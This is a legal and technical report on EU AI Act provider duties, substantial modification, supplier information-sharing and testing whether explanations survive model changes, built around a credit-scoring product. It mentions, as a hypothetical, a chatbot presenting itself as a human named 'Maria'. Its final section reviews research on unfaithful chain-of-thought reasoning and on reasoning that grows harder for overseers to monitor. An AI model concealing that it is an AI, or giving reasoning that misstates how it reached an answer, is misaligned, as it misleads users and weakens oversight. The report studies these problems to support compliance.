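Under the Commission's reading, the software firm's fine-tuning was far too small to make the firm the provider of a general-purpose model. The firm can still have substantial obligations for the loan product, because the AI Act has separate rules on who is the provider of a high-risk system, and those rules do not depend on how much compute a change took. They start to apply to credit scoring on 2 December 2027, and can then also make a reseller or a lender responsible for a system it did not build.

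### Three ways to become the provider

*Article 25*, in the European Commission's edition, treats a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party as the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system is still high-risk afterwards.
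- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The firm then takes on the provider's duties. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it normally has to cooperate with the new provider.

Only the rule on rebranding makes an exception for contracts that allocate the duties differently. A reseller that only rebrands the loan product can agree with the software firm that the firm will keep the duties. If the reseller had substantially modified the product, a contract could still require the software firm to prepare the documents or cover the reseller's losses, but the reseller would owe the duties to the authorities.

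Such a contract gives a reseller uncertain protection. Article 25(2) releases the original provider in all three situations, with no exception for contracts. On a literal reading, the product would have no provider, because the contract would free the reseller and Article 25(2) would free the software firm. A court is unlikely to accept that result, but it could hold either firm responsible. A cautious reseller would therefore obtain the technical file even if the contract leaves the work to the software firm.

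A firm can change an AI system's intended purpose without making any technical change. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although the chat system itself has not changed.

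The position is less clear if a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant and some people in human resources use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. No one decided to use the assistant for recruitment, and Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Summaries that a recruiter reads alongside the CVs seem fairly safe. Systematic comparisons are riskier because they can determine who makes the shortlist.

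The supplier's marketing matters too, because the rule on new purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk. In May 2026 the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the newsletter datalawgy, a supplier that presents a system as broadly applicable must consistently exclude high-risk uses, or the intended purpose will include them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's own examples promote them. A supplier that advertised its chatbot by demonstrating CV ranking could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

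### What the new provider owes

The new provider must have technical documentation that shows how the system meets the Act's requirements and lets authorities check this. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The European Parliament and Council extended a simplified form, previously meant for small and medium-sized firms, to somewhat larger ones. A small reseller can use the simplified form, but it still needs the facts to put in it, and the software firm holds most of those facts for the loan product.

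The new provider also takes over Article 13, under which deployers must be able to interpret the system's output. Besides the items on accuracy, purpose and planned changes, the European Commission's edition of that article requires the instructions for use to contain:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse;
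- where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people, and specifications for the input data;
- the measures for human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output;
- the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs;
- where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs.

The item on human oversight may help the lender most. The provider has to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", but that limit doesn't apply to the oversight item. A provider whose product returns only a score of 54 would find it hard to write the oversight part of the instructions.

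Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, which include the lender's duties to use the system properly and oversee it. The applicant's right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in another chapter. A provider could therefore argue that it must help the lender use the score but need not help it justify a refusal to the applicant. A lender should address this in its contract with the provider.

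### When a modification is substantial

Under Article 3(23), a firm's change to an AI system is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions. The firm makes the change after the system has gone on the market or into service. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. And the change either affects the system's compliance with Section 2 of Chapter III or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

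The software firm fine-tuned and distilled the model before selling the loan product, so that work did not modify the product. The same work would count as a modification if the firm did it on a product already in use.

*Article 43*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system even if the current deployer continues to use it. A lender that retrains the model for its own use therefore cannot avoid the assessment on the grounds that it has not sold the system. The new assessment may be fairly short. Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which does not require firms to repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not change.

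The provider of a credit-scoring system carries out the conformity assessment itself, because among Annex III uses the EU AI Act involves outside assessors only for biometric systems. The provider therefore also decides how many future changes to plan for. Planning for more changes spares it later reassessments, but it has to assess those changes at the outset. A clause reserving the right to "replace the model from time to time" would hardly show that the provider had assessed the replacement.

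### Whether a loss of interpretability counts

Article 13, which requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output, belongs to Section 2 of Chapter III. An unplanned change that leaves them unable to do so therefore affects compliance with that section and meets the definition of a substantial modification, even if the system is as accurate as before.

Suppose in 2028 a loan product runs on the 8-billion-parameter model and names the factor that lowered each applicant's score most. The software firm tests this feature by changing the named factor and checking whether the score moves as expected, which it does for 92 of 100 applications. The firm then replaces the model with a distilled student but keeps the explanation feature. The scores barely change, but the feature now passes the test for only 61 of 100 applications. Loan officers can no longer rely on the reasons they see,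 so the replacement is probably a substantial modification unless the firm had planned for it.

A fall from 92 to 90 would be harder to judge. Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently" transparent, and the product might still meet that standard. The answer then depends on what it means to "affect" compliance. *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's edition, uses a broad test that covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. If only changes that break compliance counted, which is the narrowest view, a firm would have to know the result of a new assessment before it could tell whether it needed one. The broad test, however, could require a new assessment for almost any update.

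As a middle course, Schnurr suggests that the test in official guidance should be whether a change "significantly" affects how well a system meets requirements such as robustness, freedom from bias and interpretability. He also lists distillation, and fine-tuning on different data, among the changes that may alter a system's risks.

On any of these views, the rule protects only the interpretability that a system originally had. If the first version returned only a score and its provider judged that sufficient, distilling the model removes no explanation. A provider that builds a good explanation feature and records its test results makes its own later changes easier to challenge.

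### A recruitment system and four changes to it

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources department later uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the system's first assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then go from being a deployer to being the provider.

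He then describes four smaller changes, most of which he leaves open.

In the first case, the retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies, including office and management jobs. The assessment covered only entry-level shop jobs, so the purpose has arguably changed. But the definition requires "a change to an AI system", and the retailer has changed only how it uses the system. It may have breached the instructions for use without modifying anything. Schnurr asks for guidance on uses that expand within one Annex III category.

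Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications is not a substantial modification if the provider planned it and results shift no further than the provider's plan allows. If the plan allowed a gap of 2 percentage points in accuracy between men and women and retraining produced a gap of 5, the change would fall outside the plan and probably affect compliance.

The department might instead use the vendor's controls to adjust the score weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This is probably not a substantial modification, because a vendor that supplies such controls should have assessed the settings they allow. That conclusion is less certain if the vendor tested only the default settings. Even a permitted change can make an explanation wrong, for example if a rejection letter still describes the old weights.

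Finally, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. The vendor remains the provider. According to Schnurr, whether it must assess the system again depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the update. Better accuracy would not by itself rule out a new assessment, because an explanation feature designed for the old model may not work on the new one.

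Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators, universities and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the series support or input, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Companies that often update their products would benefit from his advice against reading "substantial modification" broadly. But he also suggests a safeguard that could burden them by periodically checking whether many small updates add up to a substantial one.

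Even that check could miss a change that starts in another system. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor recalibrates a system that estimates the risks of surgery, as its plan allows. A second vendor's system raises alarms about patients based on those estimates, and it may now work less well even though no one has changed it. The loan product would have the same problem if it used a credit agency's score and the agency recalibrated that score. The lender could keep giving applicants explanations based on what the old score meant.

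### Systems already on the market

A significant change in design ends the exemption that Article 111(2) gives to older high-risk systems. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that a system originally had to be on the market before 2 August 2026 to qualify. For recruitment and credit scoring systems, the cut-off is now 2 December 2027. Under a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A firm that replaces the model in an old product can therefore bring the whole product under the Act, and the provider must then carry out a full conformity assessment.

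This comparison works badly for old systems. A modification is substantial only if the provider did not plan it in the initial conformity assessment, but an old system never had one. On a literal reading, every change is therefore unplanned, so any change that affected a requirement would end the exemption. The words "in substance" may allow a milder test, under which a provider could rely on update plans it had written before the cut-off. A provider relying on this argument should record its product's design, test results and planned updates before December 2027.

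The article also differs from the recital in mentioning only changes in design, while the recital adds changes in intended purpose. If a retailer started using an old recruitment system for staff promotions without redesigning it, the system would be exempt under the article's wording but not under the recital's. The article should prevail, because a recital cannot add a condition to it, though this result fits poorly with the rest of the Act.

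The exemption should not protect an employer that buys an ordinary chatbot in 2026 and starts ranking CVs with it in 2028, because the employer made the chatbot a high-risk system only after the cut-off. A reseller that only renames an old high-risk product has a stronger claim to the exemption, since a new name does not change the design.

### When a change removes the AI notice or the marks

Article 25 reassigns the provider's role only for high-risk systems. For an ordinary chatbot or image generator, the general definition of a provider determines who must provide the notice and machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires. That definition does not specify how much a firm must change another firm's system before it has "developed" its own.

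Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on transcripts of human debt advisers and sells it under its own brand. The original chatbot told users it was an AI system. The new one introduces itself as Maria, because the advisers in the transcripts gave their names. The company is almost certainly the provider and must restore the notice. The best place for the notice is the chat window, where further training cannot remove it.

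Marks that identify output as AI-generated can be lost when a model is modified or reused. If a separate component adds them, they are lost when a firm moves only the model into another system. If the mark lies in how the model chooses words or pixels, further training may weaken it, and a student model distilled from the original may not reproduce it. The European Commission's edition of Article 50 requires providers to make their marking robust as far as technically feasible. An original provider whose marks vanished after light fine-tuning might have to show that more robust marking was not feasible, but the firm that sells the altered system under its own name must mark that system's output.

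Article 50 requires providers to mark outputs but does not forbid deployers from removing the marks, which leaves a gap when deployers disable them for their own use. If an advertising agency removed the marking component from an image generator it licensed, it would have to mark the images only if that change made it the provider of a new system. It would still have to visibly label any deepfakes it published, and the European Commission says a deployer cannot simply rely on the provider's marks for that.

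Since 2 December 2026, the marking duty has also covered systems that were on the market before August, so it applies however old the original system is.

### Guidelines that have not appeared

In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised to issue guidelines during 2026 on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. Neither set seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Commission did publish its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July, so firms have official guidance on Article 50. The amended Act requires guidelines on Article 25 but sets no deadline for them.

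Schnurr would like the guidelines to list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software does. Such a list would help most with distillation and replaced models, where firms now have to reason from a one-sentence definition. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a section on assessment after a substantial modification, but a national guide cannot settle the question for the whole EU.

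### The loan chain

The reseller began selling the current loan product in September 2026, so the exemption covers it until its design changes significantly. If the software firm distils a new version in 2028 and sells it under its own name, the firm is the provider, because it developed a credit-scoring system and put it on the market. The developer of the original 8-billion-parameter model supplied only a component.

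If the reseller then renames the new version, it becomes the provider unless the contract leaves the duties with the software firm. A contract may not be able to do this if the software firm built the product to the reseller's order and never marketed it under its own name. The reseller would then have "had a system developed", which makes it the provider under the general definition, and that definition has no exception for contracts.

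The lender is a deployer. The table shows what would change the roles after 2 December 2027.

| Event | Provider afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reseller renames the product and changes nothing else | Reseller, unless the contract leaves the duties with the software firm |
| Reseller fine-tunes the product, with unplanned effects on its accuracy or explanations | Reseller, whatever the contract says |
| Lender moves the cut-off from 60 to 55, within the range the instructions allow | No change |
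| Lender retrains the model on its own borrowers, with unplanned effects on accuracy | Lender |
| Lender puts its own brand on the scoring system | Lender, unless the contract leaves the duties with the previous provider |
| Lender starts scoring applicants with a general-purpose chatbot | Lender |

The applicant would usually be better off if the software firm kept the duties after a simple rebranding. That firm knows how it trained the student model and can test the explanations, while the reseller may know only what is in the manual. Before buying, the lender should ask which of the two firms is the provider and check that the instructions for use name the same one.

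## What suppliers must hand down so that others can explain

The provider of the loan product must give the lender instructions for interpreting the scores, but it can only pass on what it knows. Article 53 of the AI Act covers what the developer of a general-purpose model must give to firms that build on it, and Article 25 covers what suppliers must give to the provider of a high-risk system. Neither article entitles a deployer such as the lender to that information, so the lender gets the provider's instructions for use and whatever else its contract promises.

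Article 53 already applies, but the European Parliament and Council postponed Article 25 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Even then, the current loan product will normally stay exempt. A lender whose product is already in use may therefore have only its contract to rely on.

### What the developer must document

Under Article 53 in the European Commission's edition, the developer's documents must enable firms that build AI systems on its model to comply with their own duties under the Act. *Annex XII*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the minimum contents:

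- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy;
- the release date, distribution methods and licence;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools, software and infrastructure needed to build the model into a system, and how it works with outside hardware or software;
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the developer curated it.

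This list includes nothing about why the model gives a particular output. It also leaves out test results, although the developer must put them in its technical file for regulators.

The list is only a minimum, so the software firm can ask for more if it needs more to comply. For instance, it could argue that it cannot make the loan product's scores interpretable, as Article 13 requires, without knowing where the model tends to fail. It would have a harder time asking for help with the lender's duties. *Recital 101*, in the European Commission's edition, mentions obligations under "this or other regulations", which would include the GDPR. But Article 53 mentions only the AI Act, and Article 86 puts the duty to explain a decision on the lender, not the software firm.

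### The Model Documentation Form

Developers can show that they comply with Article 53 by following a voluntary code. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a single form covering the information for regulators and for firms building on the model, with boxes beside each item to show who should receive it. The table covers the items most relevant to the loan applicant.

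| Item in the form | Do firms building on the model receive it? | Use in explaining one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and any models it was fine-tuned from | Yes | Shows which model to examine |
| Maximum input size | Yes | Could reveal that the system cut a long application short |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Could show that the developer warned against credit scoring |
| Type, origin and curation of training data | Yes | Very little |
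| Hash or other proof of the model's identity | No | Would help confirm which model was in use |
| Training steps and reasons for the main design choices | No | Gives background on what the developer trained the model to do |
| Measures against bias in the training data | No | Could suggest which groups of applicants to test |

The maximum input size is the item most likely to explain a refusal directly. Suppose the loan product sends the model 6,000 tokens of bank statements, but the model accepts only 4,000. If the applicant's salary payments appear in the last 2,000, they never reach the model. The software firm could find this error by comparing the form with its own logs.

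The form is little help in tracing a distilled model. Developers use it to name any general-purpose models they modified or fine-tuned, but it does not mention distillation. A developer that trained its model on text from a teacher model would tick a box for synthetic data, and firms building on the model can see that answer. The developer would name the teacher in a separate answer about how it obtained its data, which only regulators receive.

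A firm that fine-tunes a model also needs to know whether it has used more than a third of the original training compute. The form gives regulators the compute and the number of training tokens, but gives downstream firms neither. Annex XII requires the number of parameters, but downstream firms get only a range, such as 5 to 15 billion.

Developers that sign the European Commission's code commit to providing information beyond what the form contains if a firm building on their model needs it to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act. They must supply it within 14 days except in unusual circumstances, subject to trade secret protections. They must also keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model reached the market. The code does not commit them to keeping the old models, so a developer could produce a 2026 form in 2034 but be unable to run the model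 it describes.

These promises cover the software firm only if it intends to "integrate" the developer's model into an AI system. The loan product contains the distilled student, not the original, so the developer could argue that nobody integrated its model. The software firm would have a stronger claim if it asked while still deciding whether to ship the larger model.

### Open-source models

If the developer's model qualifies for the open-source exemption from Article 53, the code's documentation measures don't apply to it either, so the software firm cannot rely on the 14-day deadline.

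This loss is smaller than it looks for explaining decisions, because with the weights the software firm can change one input at a time and measure the effect, which is more useful for that purpose than anything in Annex XII. But the weights don't come with a list of the failures the developer has already found, and the firm may take months to rediscover them.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission lets exempt developers place reasonable, safety-oriented restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. A developer might therefore be able to prohibit credit scoring and keep the exemption, though the Commission has not defined which restrictions qualify. A software firm should check for such a restriction before it starts work.

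### When another firm becomes the provider

When a reseller, lender or other firm takes over the provider's role, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate closely with it. Since the July 2026 amendment, the European Commission's edition of the article has specified what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties;
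- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Suppose the reseller retrains the 2028 version of the loan product and becomes its provider. The software firm knows that the explanation feature often names the wrong factor for self-employed applicants. It must now tell the reseller this, and must let the reseller run test applications if they are needed to assess the product. Without the disclosure, the reseller might test only applications from employees and conclude that the feature works.

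The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The software firm cannot use this exception because it sells its loan product for credit scoring, so the product is already high-risk. The exception would apply if the lender instead started scoring applicants with a general-purpose chatbot whose supplier had ruled out high-risk uses. The lender would then become the provider of a high-risk system and have to document how it works, but would have no right to documents, warnings or access from the supplier. Unless the supplier helps voluntarily, the lender probably cannot comply and should not use the chatbot for credit scoring.

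The exception is badly drafted because it cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. Read literally, it would leave a chatbot supplier that prohibited high-risk use responsible as a provider, but release one that allowed it. A court would probably limit the exception to cooperation and documents, since its closing words mention only those.

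Article 25(2) also covers only AI systems. The developer of the 8-billion-parameter model released a model, not a system, so the software firm cannot use Article 25(2) to get information from that developer.

### A written agreement with each supplier

Article 25(4) covers any model, system, tool, service, component or process that a third party supplies for a high-risk system. The third party and the provider of the high-risk system must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

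*EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The amended Article 25(4) expressly names AI models.

Suppliers that make tools or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The software firm can use a free library to calculate which inputs affected a score most without an agreement with its supplier, but if it builds the product on an open-weight general-purpose model, it needs an agreement with the model's developer. The developer may therefore not have to provide documentation under Article 53 but still have to agree in writing what help it will give.

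Distillation may remove that duty. Article 25(4) applies to models "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, and the student model in the loan product has none of the developer's weights. The developer could argue that its model was used to build the product but is not used in it, and the wording supports this argument. A firm that replaces a fine-tuned model with a distilled one may then lose its claim to information about the original, even though the student may have learned some of the original's faults.

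### Weights from a public repository

A firm that downloads weights from a public site usually has no contact with the developer. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement, but the two firms do not have to negotiate it individually. The developer could publish standard terms with the weights, which firms would accept when they download them. Those terms could list the documents, the known limitations, a contact for questions, and the help the developer offers with testing.

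A standard licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 is unlikely to be enough on its own. It is in writing, but it permits use and disclaims warranties without specifying any information or assistance that the developer must provide. Whether downloading the model creates a binding agreement also depends on national contract law. A separate support contract would be safer for the software firm. If the developer refuses to sign one, the firm can test the model itself and keep a record of its request, but neither step creates an agreement, so the firm may have to choose another model.

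The Act allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms free of charge. Terms written for downloaded models would be especially useful because a developer could adopt them once for all users.

Developers may want commitments in return. Orrick notes that perhaps nobody will update a model's documentation after a small fine-tuning, and reads the Commission's guidelines as implicitly leaving the original provider responsible unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. It therefore advises developers to require modifiers to report changes, supply documentation, accept audits and cover resulting fines. Orrick infers this reading from what the guidelines leave unsaid, and it is hard to apply to public downloads, since the developer may not know who has changed its model. Orrick also warns that adding such terms to an open-source licence could endanger the exemption. Terms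 that only commit the developer to helping users should carry less risk, because they do not restrict how the model is used.

### Trade secrets between firms

Under Article 25(5), the duties in paragraphs 2 and 3 do not override the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. Article 25(5) does not mention paragraph 4, which covers written agreements. This may be a drafting error, because paragraph 3 only sets out who counts as the provider when an AI system is a safety component of another product, and does not require anyone to share information.

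A supplier can't rely on Article 25(5) to refuse an agreement under Article 25(4), but ordinary trade secret law still protects it. A recital also states that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets. But a supplier can't use secrecy to justify withholding everything under Article 25(2), because that paragraph expressly requires technical documentation and access.

For disputes between firms, Article 25 has no procedure like the one in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, so the firms should agree on one in advance. They could let an independent expert examine the disputed material and report only the conclusion.

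A confidentiality clause can also prevent the lender from passing on an explanation. Suppose the software firm tells the lender that short employment lowered the score, but the contract forbids the lender from disclosing how the model works. The lender would then breach its contract by telling the applicant the reason. The clause needs exceptions for explanations that the law requires and for disclosures to courts and authorities.

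### Suppliers the provider has never dealt with

Many firms use models hosted by a cloud company. They have a contract with that company, but often none with the model's developer or the company that supplied the fine-tuning data. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes two ways for information to reach such a firm. Each supplier could deal with the firm directly, or each company could collect information from its own supplier and pass it down the chain.

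The text of Article 25(4) fits direct dealing better, because it refers only to agreements between the provider and its suppliers. But a provider can't make an agreement with a firm it can't identify. Some systems also call outside services while they run. An AI agent that checks job applicants might consult a search engine whose operator doesn't know it is contributing to a high-risk system.

Schnurr therefore prefers that information pass along existing contracts. He would limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. He would also let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they marketed their product for such uses or knew about and accepted them.

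This would work well for search engines, but less well for models. Lawmakers deliberately kept open-source general-purpose models within Article 25(4), although people who download them rarely have a contract about a particular system. If the duty required such a contract, most of those models would fall outside it, and the lawmakers' choice would have little effect. Passing information down a chain also fails if one firm leaves something out. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act gives little detail on what firms further up the chain owe each other, and asks for guidance.

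How a supplier shares information should depend on how sensitive it is. A supplier can publish general facts about a model and give performance results to a customer under a confidentiality agreement. For the most sensitive material, Schnurr suggests giving it to a regulator or a trusted private body that checks it without passing it on. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this, because it requires suppliers to give the information to the provider. A private body could still do the check under a contract, since the provider would receive the result.

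Suppliers should send some information without being asked, especially about updates, because customers cannot ask about changes they haven't heard of. Other information becomes relevant only when customers investigate a particular case, so they have to request it.

Schnurr matches types of information to several of the Act's requirements, including risk management, data quality and accuracy. He leaves the articles on technical documentation, transparency to deployers and human oversight for later work. These matter most for explanations, so providers must work out for themselves what to ask suppliers for.

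### Cost and secrecy

Suppliers object that broad duties to share information could become very expensive. If thousands of firms use a company's model, it might receive thousands of different questionnaires, and speculative requests could delay urgent ones. Sharing performance data and internal tests may also help competitors or attackers. Schnurr warns that some suppliers might stop serving high-risk fields, which would be a serious loss in areas such as medicine. Microsoft, which was involved in CERRE's series, hosts other companies' models on its cloud service.

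The duty is narrower than this objection suggests, because Article 25(4) covers only what the provider needs to comply with the Act. A supplier can therefore ask which obligation a request relates to. Schnurr also proposes that the more an input affects a system's risks, the more the provider should be able to ask about it. On that basis, the supplier of the model that calculates a credit score should answer many more questions than the supplier of the database that stores the score. Suppliers could answer most routine questions with standard documents.

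Explanations also require less secret information than suppliers tend to assume. A counterfactual, for instance, takes only a few reruns of the application with some details changed. A customer could misuse this access by submitting millions of applications and training a copy of the model on the scores. The supplier can prevent this by limiting queries, for example to a few dozen per refused applicant, which would not be enough to copy much of the model.

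Keeping old versions of a small model takes little storage. The weights of the 1-billion-parameter student fill about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so 20 versions would fit on an ordinary memory stick. The objection is stronger for very large hosted models, which need expensive hardware to run. Their suppliers could reasonably charge for reruns or offer them only on certain days.

### Terms the lender should ask for

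The reseller can promise the lender only what it can obtain from the software firm, so both contracts need the same terms. Any firm that modifies the product also needs these terms from its own suppliers. Schnurr notes that unequal bargaining power may prevent a fair agreement. A small lender that cannot get these terms should look for a product that it can run on its own computers, so that it can keep old versions and run tests without the supplier's help.

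The supplier should give notice, perhaps 30 days ahead, of any change that could affect scores or explanations. The notice clause should cover the whole system, not just the model. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a credit advice chatbot that looks up documents in an index. After the operator rebuilds the index, the chatbot's rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%, although the model's weights have not changed. A clause that covered only "new model versions" would not require notice of this change. Without notice, the lender might keep sending applicants reasons that were accurate only for the old system.

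The lender also needs to be able to test the explanations before purchase and after each change. The supplier should let it submit test applications in bulk, see unrounded scores, and show the results to an auditor or authority. Many software contracts restrict benchmarking or reverse engineering, so the contract should explicitly allow these tests. Without them, the lender must rely on the supplier's claim that the explanation feature works. If the feature began naming the wrong factor in 4 cases out of 10, the lender might find out only when applicants complained.

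The supplier should keep every version that has scored an applicant, along with the settings and software needed to run it, for as long as national law lets an applicant bring a claim. The contract should also require a record of exactly what the model received. Schnurr points out that firms using a model through a cloud service often can't see the logs kept there. If the system adds retrieved documents to an application, the lender can't reconstruct the input from the form alone. Without the old version and that record, any counterfactual the lender gives may be false for the contested decision. An independent custodian should hold a copy in case the supplier closes.

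Finally, the supplier should help with individual requests by a fixed deadline. The lender normally has one month to answer a request under the GDPR. If the reseller and the software firm each took the 14 days that the code of practice allows model developers, 28 days would pass before the lender could start its letter. A 10-day limit for the whole chain would be safer, with a named contact at the firm that holds the answer. The contract should also specify what an answer must contain, such as the three inputs that lowered the score most and at least two changes that would have led to approval. Otherwise the supplier could meet the deadline with a general description of the model, and the lender still couldn't tell the applicant why it refused the loan.

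## Testing whether explanations survive a change to the model

A lender that has kept the old version of its product and has permission to run tests still has to decide what to test. Testing accuracy alone is not enough, because a new version can predict repayment as well as the old one but weigh applicants' finances differently. The reasons in the lender's letters may then be wrong.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the model's output. After a model is changed, an explanation can be unfaithful because the firm still uses one written for the old model, or because the method that generates explanations works less well on the new one.

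### How each kind of explanation can break

Input scores show how much each input contributed to a result. A common version, the Shapley value, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a typical applicant scores 70. Putting in only this applicant's card debt lowers the score to 60, putting in only their short time in the job lowers it to 66, and putting in both lowers it to 54. The debt lowers the score by 10 points if it is added first and 12 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −11. The Shapley value for the short time in the job is −5, and together the two values account for the 16 points lost.

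In a retrained model the same four scores might be 70, 66, 62 and 54. The debt now lowers the score by 6 points and the job lowers it by 10. The applicant still scores 54 and the lender still refuses the loan, but the main reason is now the job instead of the debt. Anyone who compared only the final scores would miss this change.

A counterfactual explanation describes only the model version that produced it. If the model is then retrained, an applicant could repay €2,000 of debt as advised and still be rejected.

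Many language models write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer may not depend on this reasoning, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached the answer. To test whether it does, researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or replace it with dots. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not produce it. *Position* (2026) describes a test closer to what a refused applicant needs, in which the tester changes the factors described as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. The 1-billion-parameter student in the loan product returns only probabilities, so it has no written reasoning to test, but its 8-billion-parameter teacher may have some.

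Other tools read a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from those numbers, such as whether the text contains personal data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a short list of active "features", which people then try to label. Both tools learn how one model arranges its activations, and further training of that model can change the arrangement.

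### How good the original explanations were

Testing whether a change has damaged an explanation requires a good explanation of the original model, which is often lacking. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because it increasingly needs such work to investigate misbehaviour by current models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

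In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is optimistic about the older goal and argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, better tools will be possible, but knowing what each neuron responds to is not yet enough to explain why one applicant scored 54.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a software firm moves its product to a newer base model, the written reasoning could therefore become less faithful even before the firm fine-tunes the model.

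Asking a model for better reasoning does not seem to help much. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the sentiment of 100 texts. When prompted to explain why each step was necessary, the model produced more steps, but a measure of how much the steps mattered to the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Another prompt raised that measure from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

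### Fine-tuning and written reasoning

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and mathematical questions. They cut off each model's reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and recorded how often the final answer stayed the same. They also replaced later steps with filler, and reworded others to check whether the answer depended on particular phrases.

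Fine-tuning Llama on one of the medical datasets or on the common-sense questions generally made its reasoning less faithful, regardless of the size of the small set of weights being trained. In one example, the fine-tuned model repeated almost the same sentence about a patient's eye pain at every step. The faithfulness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little, though GPT-4's had less room to fall because many of its steps already seemed to have little effect on its answers.

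The training data probably explains part of this. Only the mathematical dataset included worked reasoning, while the other two trained the model to answer straight away. Llama's reasoning was more faithful after training on the mathematical dataset than after training on the others. The software firm in the loan chain trained its model in a similar way to the other two, on past applications and their outcomes, so it should expect the same problem. The models tested are also old, and GPT-4's results suggest that a larger model might be less affected.

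*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines image-interpreting models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. As training continued, accuracy rose but the reasoning agreed with the final answer less often. For example, a model might reason that the answer is "left" and then answer "right". Another language model judged whether the reasoning and answer agreed, and two further judge models gave very similar verdicts.

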